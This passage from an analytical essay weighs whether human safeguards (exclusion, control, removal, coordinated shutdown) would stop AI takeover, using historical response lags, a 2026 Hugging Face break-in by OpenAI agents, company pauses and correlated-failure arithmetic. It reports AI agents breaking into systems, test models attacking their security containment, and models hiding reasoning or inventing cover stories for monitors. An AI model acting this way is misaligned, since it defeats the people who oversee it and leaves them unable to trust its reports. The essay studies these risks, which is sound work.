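| Boeing 737 MAX | October 2018: the first crash kills 189 people | March 2019: regulators ground the plane worldwide | 4½ months |

Complete bans took longer still. Britain didn't ban all asbestos until 1999, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021. Both substances harmed people slowly, and companies that profited from them could dispute the cause of any one illness. A slow handover to AI would be similar, because nobody could point to the day it did the damage.

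Governments moved faster on ozone, although the damage was invisible and they had to cooperate. Within four years of the warning that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could damage the ozone layer, the United States banned most aerosol sprays that used them. After British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, countries agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 28 months. A few companies made most CFCs and could develop substitutes. AI also has few leading developers, but a safe substitute that does the same work may be much harder to find.

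Programmers mostly ignored the year-2000 bug for decades, then fixed it in time. They knew the exact deadline, and each company could repair its own computers without waiting for its rivals. People still argue about how much of the expensive work was necessary, since some countries that did little had few problems. Nobody knows when an AI point of no return would come, so people won't have a known deadline to prompt them to act.

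The grounding of the 737 MAX is the most encouraging case for speed, but it came only after a second crash. After the first, in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration let the plane keep flying. That December, its own analysts estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The second crash killed 157 people in March 2019. China grounded the plane the next day, and the United States did so two days later. Airlines could manage without the MAX because it was still a small part of their fleets. If every airliner had been a MAX, grounding it would have stopped most air travel.

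We can't use these five cases to estimate how likely a society is to act in time, and an average of their lags would be meaningless. They are famous cases in which the danger was real (or, for the year-2000 bug, at least real enough to warrant repairs), so they leave out false alarms that people rightly ignored and disasters averted so early that few remember them. The lags also depend on what counts as the first warning. If we count from 1993, when a widely read article in *Computerworld* predicted chaos, the lag for the year-2000 bug falls from 27 years to five.

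The cases show that societies can act very slowly or very quickly, including on dangers that experts had explained clearly. They also suggest, more tentatively, that people act faster when they can see who died, when someone already has the authority to act, and when a substitute is ready.

### What OpenAI delayed

OpenAI's response to its agents' break-in looks slow or fast depending on the date from which it is measured. Someone at the company had seen the agents' message board almost eight weeks before responders discovered the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report it published the same day says only that they "could have", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

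Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it immediately paused research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. Much of this was expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring alone needs about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors.

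A second warning came from the company's next model, Astra. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might be its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking. A model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required extra monitoring based on preliminary evidence and confirmed the rating only on 1 September, so the advance trigger worked as intended, at least inside one company.

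Astra's release was delayed by some weeks because "everything was paused after Hugging Face", a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities. OpenAI did so without its main rival, Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its own safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down.

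OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, less than six weeks after it discovered the break-in. *Path to Astra* (2026) also gives OpenAI's reasons for going ahead with the release. In a test modelled on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. This large improvement is a better argument for taking one more step than Sabien's experts seem likely to offer. But because the test was modelled on the last incident, it mostly shows that the same incident is less likely to happen again.

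The company slowed down again soon afterwards. According to The Rupture Brief, the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote on 30 November that it had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, at "a real competitive cost". Their essay does not mention any outside body that checked this.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company wanted to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that six weeks is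 "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. Its response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), gives a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and presumably its methods keep improving, so that the training run achieves more when it starts.

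Waiting periods would have a larger effect, according to the same group. A company would develop a new model but not use it to improve later models until a set time had passed. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Lifland gives these median estimates:

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
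|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Both estimates are very uncertain and assume that the waits continue as AI speeds up its own development. Still, a two-week wait applied every time could matter several times more than a single six-week delay.

If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make the model much harder to steal, that could be worth more than the two or three days of delay. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it will. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, one reader asked whether the company might have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick.

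A deeper disagreement is about how much time people need. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that careful choices can make the risks very small. He rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Because that is longer than America's lead over China, the two countries would need an agreement, and he wants AI research to pause as soon as possible to give them time to negotiate one. Mowshowitz (2026) also considers Anthropic's standard of caution badly inadequate in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If Lifland and Mowshowitz are right, delays of weeks are far too short, even though they come early enough.

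### Fears inside the companies

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. In tests, the models have been difficult or impossible to contain, and the most advanced ones have sometimes hidden their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them.

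This supports the premise that people can recognise the danger, since staff are doing so while the models are still inside the company. It is weaker evidence that they will agree, because some employees think the problems are fixable while others want companies to stop training new models altogether. Several said that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and feared that profits would come first. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

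The sources were anonymous, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a journalist, so it is hard to know how common these views are. Keeping the models inside the companies would stop utilities and banks from relying on them, but an unreleased model can still do harm, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

### How much time there may be

The forecasts have changed abruptly. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in their group's scenario *AI 2027*, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. As late as August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their forecasts had hardly changed.

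In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, the group member who expected the fastest progress had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

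The main reason was an investigation by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI might account for about 80% of the current speed-up. These estimates are uncertain. iFeng, a Chinese news site, reports that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave a speed-up of between 1.1 and 2.9 times. METR's argument also depends on the claim that faster growth in computing could not explain the change, but METR removed the evidence for this claim from its public report.

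Other experts are at least as worried. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause. Mowshowitz also notes that there are many sceptics. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani, for example, expect organisations to change slowly even if AI improves fast, which would give utilities more time to act than these forecasts suggest.

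A forecast that moved this far in three months could move again in either direction, which is a reason to be cautious about any particular year but not a reason to wait. If there is even a one in three chance that AI will surpass top experts before 2028, a society that takes 13 years to respond, as the world did after the ozone warning, would very probably be too late, while one that responds in 4½ months could still have time.

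### Whether warnings change policy

Optimists can make a strong case from the events of 2026 that societies would act in time. OpenAI stopped important work almost as soon as it understood the break-in, without waiting for a court or a regulator, and gave up some of its lead to do so. Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act within days, and state prosecutors began to investigate. By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed a major training run without an incident of its own to prompt the delay. No one had died, and the warning had done limited damage. The response was still remarkably quick compared with the responses to leaded petrol, asbestos or even the 737 MAX, which was grounded only after a second crash.

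On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies also signed an accord on superintelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Amodei, the White House has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. American participants in RAND's simulated crisis wanted such a channel in 2025.

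This evidence counts heavily against part of Sabien's argument. In March 2025 he forecast that people would not slow down or take a problematic system offline without new coordination structures. Less than 18 months later, one company had done both on its own. The prediction that debate would continue while the companies kept working was too pessimistic, at least for a warning this clear.

However, the binding responses have been slow, unlike the voluntary ones. The accord creates no legal duties, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The Kill Switch Act was still in committee 130 days after it was introduced. In June, Amodei compared political institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who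 needs a whole day to say hello. Voluntary action may be enough while the leading companies are worried and able to wait, but a company that thinks it is about to win the race may decide not to.

The companies also acted when it was least disruptive, since no hospital or power company relied on the model behind the break-in, or on Astra before its release. The toy model predicts this kind of action in the first year or two. We can infer little from it about what people would do in the fourth year, when removal might look more like the Pentagon's slow replacement of Claude.

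None of these responses made any utility, bank or hospital less dependent on AI. They slowed the arrival of stronger models, which gives operators more time to prepare but doesn't force them to. Regulators could respond to the next warning by requiring operators to practise running without AI.

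## How likely the safeguards are to fail together

Sabien's claim holds only if exclusion, control, removal and coordinated shutdown all fail or come too late. Suppose each fails half the time, counting late action as failure. If the failures are independent, all four fail together about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), and the safeguards protect people the other 94%.

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, considers four safeguards: AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity, people ban the research, the goals of powerful AI don't include destroying humanity, and people can reliably detect and disable any AI whose goals do. Disagreements about how likely each safeguard is to fail compound quickly. Someone who gives each a 10% chance of failing gets a total risk of 1 in 10,000, while someone who gives each a 90% chance gets 66%.

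The formula uses the probability that each safeguard fails once the earlier ones have failed. It therefore works even when the safeguards affect each other, but only if people adjust their estimates to account for the earlier failures. Anyone who enters 50% four times has in effect assumed that the safeguards fail independently.

### One shared cause

Now suppose there is a 40% chance that competition and dependence are strong, in which case each safeguard fails 95% of the time. Otherwise each fails 20% of the time. Each still fails half the time overall, because 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 20% = 50%. But the chance that all four fail is 0.4 × 0.95⁴ + 0.6 × 0.2⁴, or about 33%, five times as high as before.

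The reason is that one failure makes the next more likely:

| Safeguard | Chance of failure on its own | Chance of failure if the earlier ones have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 50% | 50% |
| Control | 50% | 77% |
| Removal | 50% | 90% |
| Coordinated shutdown | 50% | 94% |

If exclusion fails, that is evidence that the pressure is strong, and it raises the probability of strong pressure from 40% to 76%. After three safeguards have failed, the probability is almost 99%, so people would almost always need the shutdown under strong pressure, which is when it works worst.

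Dung and Mai (2025) give a more extreme example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten safeguards each failed 10% of the time, and their failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always failed on the same occasions, all ten would fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them would add no protection.

A safeguard can therefore be valuable just because it fails at different times from the others. In the example with a shared cause, if an operator replaced one safeguard with another that also fails half the time, but whose failures are unrelated to competition or dependence, the chance that all four fail would drop from 33% to 17%. By contrast, making one of the original safeguards perfect only when the pressure is weak would hardly change that chance.

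The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how strongly these safeguards are linked. But the calculation shows that assessing each reply separately isn't enough to determine how safe people are.

### What links the safeguards

At least three causes could weaken all four safeguards:

| Cause | Exclusion | Control | Removal | Coordinated shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Companies that refuse AI have higher costs | Checking slows a company down | A company that stops its AI may lose customers | Anyone who keeps running gains from the others' halt |
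| Dependence | New services assume that AI is available | Staff lose the skills to judge its work | Nobody is ready to take over | The damage makes officials hesitate |
| An AI that hides its intentions | It seems safe to adopt | Overseers approve harmful actions | Monitors miss the signs or cannot trust the logs | Governments doubt that the threat is real |

The safeguards also affect each other directly. When exclusion fails, people start to rely on AI, which makes it harder to remove. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, finds a similar link in Cappelen and colleagues' model. People will probably use AI to oversee AI, so if they can't build AI with acceptable goals, they also lose some of their best tools for catching AI with unacceptable ones. Under Grossi's assumptions, this link alone raises the 6.25% to about 9.4%. Sienicki and Sienicki add that failures can become correlated when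 essential institutions share the same models or infrastructure.

Cheap safeguards may be particularly likely to fail together. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI safe against seven ways they can fail. Three techniques that fit easily into current training methods shared almost all their weaknesses. Two much more expensive techniques avoided most of these weaknesses, but companies might not pay for them. Safeguards for infrastructure probably follow a similar pattern. Written policies and approval buttons are cheap but rely on people who are under pressure, while separate protective equipment and staff who can work without AI cost more but rely less on such people.

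Some links are weaker than they appear in the table. For example, competition puts less pressure on a grid operator than on a bank, and it has no effect on a relief valve. A failure can also frighten people into strengthening the later safeguards.

### What a visible incident could change

Suppose an incident cuts the chance of strong pressure from 40% to 20%, because regulators impose the same limits on every company and operators start practising without AI. Each safeguard would then fail 35% of the time instead of 50%, and the chance that all four fail would drop from 33% to 16%. An incident can have this effect because it makes strong pressure, the shared cause of the safeguards' failures, less likely.

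Cappelen and colleagues suggest that an accident is more likely to lead to a ban on further AI research if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if developers could not easily have prevented it by adjusting the system. Small accidents happen more often, but fewer people would support a ban because of them. The *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships, but nobody has banned cars, which kill over a million people a year.

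AI clearly caused the break-in at Hugging Face, but the damage was limited and better monitoring might have prevented it. The lack of lasting limits on companies' use of AI since then is therefore unsurprising.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives further reasons not to rely on warnings. People may correct the behaviour they saw without correcting its cause. For example, penalising an AI for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people detect. More capable systems can also better predict what people will notice, so warnings may become rarer even if the danger is growing. Fewer incidents after 2026 could therefore mean that systems are safer or that they are better at avoiding detection.

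A strong reaction could even backfire. Grossi imagines that a warning leads to a ban and research money disappears, but someone eventually builds powerful AI anyway. People would then have to control it with outdated methods. This is a reason to continue safety research during any pause, and perhaps to spend more on it.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that preventing a small accident may remove the warning that would have prevented a much larger one. Operators should still prevent small accidents. They could get some of the same warning by publishing their near misses, as airlines do, although a near miss will probably frighten people less.

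### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith wrote the best-known attempt to estimate the risk step by step while working at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation. The report is about AI that seeks power over people in ways nobody intended, and it covers the period up to 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

| Premise | Carlsmith's 2021 estimate |
|---|---|
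| People can afford to build AI that plans, understands power, and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such AI safely than to build an unsafe version that still looks attractive | 40% |
| Some of the AI in use seeks power and causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
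| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

The fifth premise covers human correction. Carlsmith expects that serious incidents could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. The 40% means that people would still have a 60% chance of containing AI even after it had done a trillion dollars of damage. Sabien seems much more pessimistic about this step. Replacing the 40% with 80%, with the other estimates unchanged, doubles the total to about 10%.

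The estimate is also out of date. Companies now have obvious incentives to build capable agents, and some forecasters expect AI that beats top experts within a few years. Someone who treated the first two premises as certain and kept Carlsmith's other numbers would also get about 10%.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, followed the same steps with different numbers in the Alignment Newsletter and got 3%, which he later thought should be about 4%. He was more optimistic than Carlsmith about possible remedies, but called the difference tiny compared with the overall uncertainty.

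### Does multiplying many steps mislead?

Critics say this method makes the risk look too small. People rarely feel sure enough to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps lowers the final estimate. Someone who gives each of six steps 80% gets 26%. If they split each step in two and give each of the twelve new steps 80%, they get 7%, although nothing about the world has changed. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

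Carlsmith acknowledges this problem and two others. People may forget to adjust for the earlier steps, which is the mistake of filling in 50% four times. A catastrophe could also happen even if some premises were false, so the total is a lower bound. To counter the first two problems, Carlsmith restated the argument with fewer steps, and also as a positive argument about how things could go well.

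The framing may be the deeper problem. Nate Soares of MIRI objected that it may be more natural to see catastrophe as having many possible routes, any one of which is enough. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* suggests asking how humanity reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If that took four successes and each had a 50% chance, humanity would reach safety only 6% of the time. Guessing 50% for each step is therefore not neutral, because whether humanity looks safe or doomed depends on whether the steps lead to catastrophe or to safety.

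In infrastructure, one successful safeguard is enough to stop one dangerous AI, but people would have to succeed again with the next. If all four safeguards failed together 6.25% of the time, and people faced ten dangerous systems one after another, the chance of at least one complete failure would be about 48%.

Estimates can also be too high because they leave out ways of surviving that nobody has thought of. Nobody knows how many of these unknown safeguards to add, but Grossi notes that adding one with a 50% chance of working halves the 6.25%, and that adding four reduces it to 0.4%.

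Carlsmith replies to the critics that using fewer steps in an argument can hide how many things must go wrong, and that some events do require many steps. That seems right. Breaking an argument into steps is a good way to find out where people disagree, as the comparison between Sabien and Carlsmith on correction shows. It is a much less reliable way to estimate the overall probability, and readers should not take any of the totals here as a forecast.

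### Past successes

Someone could have used Sabien's reasoning to predict failures that never happened. For example, distrust between governments did not prevent the Montreal Protocol on CFCs. Carlsmith says that in 1950 he would have expected more countries to have nuclear weapons by 2021 than actually did. People have also refrained from cloning humans.

An argument that predicts failure almost every time is weak evidence about any particular case. Suppose Sabien's reasoning would have predicted failure in 90% of the cases where societies failed and in 60% of those where they succeeded. Its prediction of failure should then raise a starting estimate of 50% to only 60%.

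Sabien's best reply is that these cases were easier. Manufacturers could develop substitutes for CFCs, few people depended on human cloning, and neither technology could hide or resist. He also predicts failure only if people don't build new institutions, and the ozone treaty was a new institution. This is a good answer, but it means the case against the five replies has to depend on what is special about AI rather than on general pessimism about politics.

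### Who has to prove what

Another complaint is that Sabien makes the optimists explain how things will go well, when he is the one making the surprising claim. Cappelen and colleagues openly say that their own approach puts the burden of proof on sceptics. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) describes that approach as one where decision-makers start by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then look for ways out. Sienicki and Sienicki instead want a separate argument for each step towards disaster, because evidence for one step does not support the whole path.

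In defence of Sabien, people don't usually wait for proof to guard against a disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA launched in 1986 despite engineers' warnings. If the possible loss is large enough, even a fairly low probability should make people act. Critics call this "Pascal's mugging", because it seems to let anyone block anything by inventing a big enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the probabilities people give for AI are far from tiny.

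Surveys support that answer, though not very precisely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) quotes estimates from 1,321 AI researchers, with a median risk of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The paper also tested AI models, whose estimates were much closer together, at about 10%. The models learned from similar text, so their agreement is weak evidence.

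The evidence needed to justify an action should probably depend on what the action costs. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a $10 billion failure, and practising without AI would cut that risk by a fifth. Operators should then be willing to pay up to $20 million for the practice, even if they think Sabien is almost certainly wrong. Switching off a national grid would need far stronger evidence. This reasoning about costs doesn't make his prediction more likely.

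### Harmful goals and great ability

Sabien's essay doesn't explain how AI would come to have harmful goals, and critics doubt that it would. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that businesses may prefer AI that carries out a role predictably to AI that pursues its objective by any available means. An AI could make plans for a supermarket chain without trying to take over the world for it. Grace also argues that slightly wrong goals may be harmless, since people already live with others whose values differ from theirs. Modern AI learned to draw human faces without leaving out the nose, and it might learn human values equally well.

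Grace describes what people would see if these objections were right. For example, AI systems would rarely do anything shocking, and most demand would be for systems that only transform inputs, such as chatbots and image generators. Events since then have gone partly against this, as companies have adopted agents widely and the break-in at Hugging Face was shocking. But nothing suggests that OpenAI's agents wanted power for its own sake, so the harder question about goals is still open.

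Sabien could also answer that the danger doesn't require superintelligence. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that millions of human-level AIs might be enough if people had put them in charge of much of the economy and the armed forces.

Still, this is probably the most serious objection to the critique, because takeover is less likely than failure of the safeguards. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a capable AI with harmful goals appears. If that chance is independent of everything else, the 33% chance of joint failure gives a takeover risk of about 6.5%. But competition could also lead developers to skip expensive safety work. If the chance of such an AI is 40% under strong competitive pressure and about 7% otherwise, the overall chance is still 20%, but the takeover risk doubles to 13%.

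### Unlikely is different from impossible

An unreliable safeguard may still work. If each of the four has a 40% chance of working and they are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one works.

Sabien's best answer is that the safeguards are not independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance of strong pressure, and each safeguard fails 95% of the time under it and 25% of the time otherwise. Each safeguard has a 40% chance of working overall, but the chance that at least one works is 59%, compared with 87% if they were independent. At least one would still be more likely than not to work, so to show that takeover is the likely outcome, Sabien would have to show that the failures are more strongly linked, or the safeguards weaker, than in this example.

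Predictions like Sabien's can also change the outcome. If operators prepare because they believe they will probably miss the window, their preparation may make the prediction wrong. Sabien is clearly hoping for this in his essay for MIRI.

### If AI stayed below superintelligence

If AI became about as capable as skilled people but no better, removal would probably be the strongest of the five counterarguments. People have already done it at OpenAI and the Pentagon, and such an AI could not foresee all their moves.

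Limits on the AI's actions would still provide some control, because engineers could reasonably hope to find most of the harmful combinations of permitted actions before the AI did. Human approval of each action would remain a weak safeguard, because people already miss the errors of much less capable systems.

Only the narrow form of exclusion would last. A general ban would be no easier to maintain, because companies would still want the savings. But grid operators would still have a reason to keep an AI that continued to make mistakes away from switches and valves.

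Broad coordinated shutdowns would be as difficult and deadly as before, but people would rarely need them. A large group of human-level agents could still copy itself between computers, so plans to shut down particular data centres would be somewhat useful to governments.

The reply about timing would improve least. People would probably get more warnings, since less capable systems are worse at hiding what they do. But staff skills and backups could disappear just as quickly under an ordinary AI, and the longer it worked well, the less reason people would see to maintain them.
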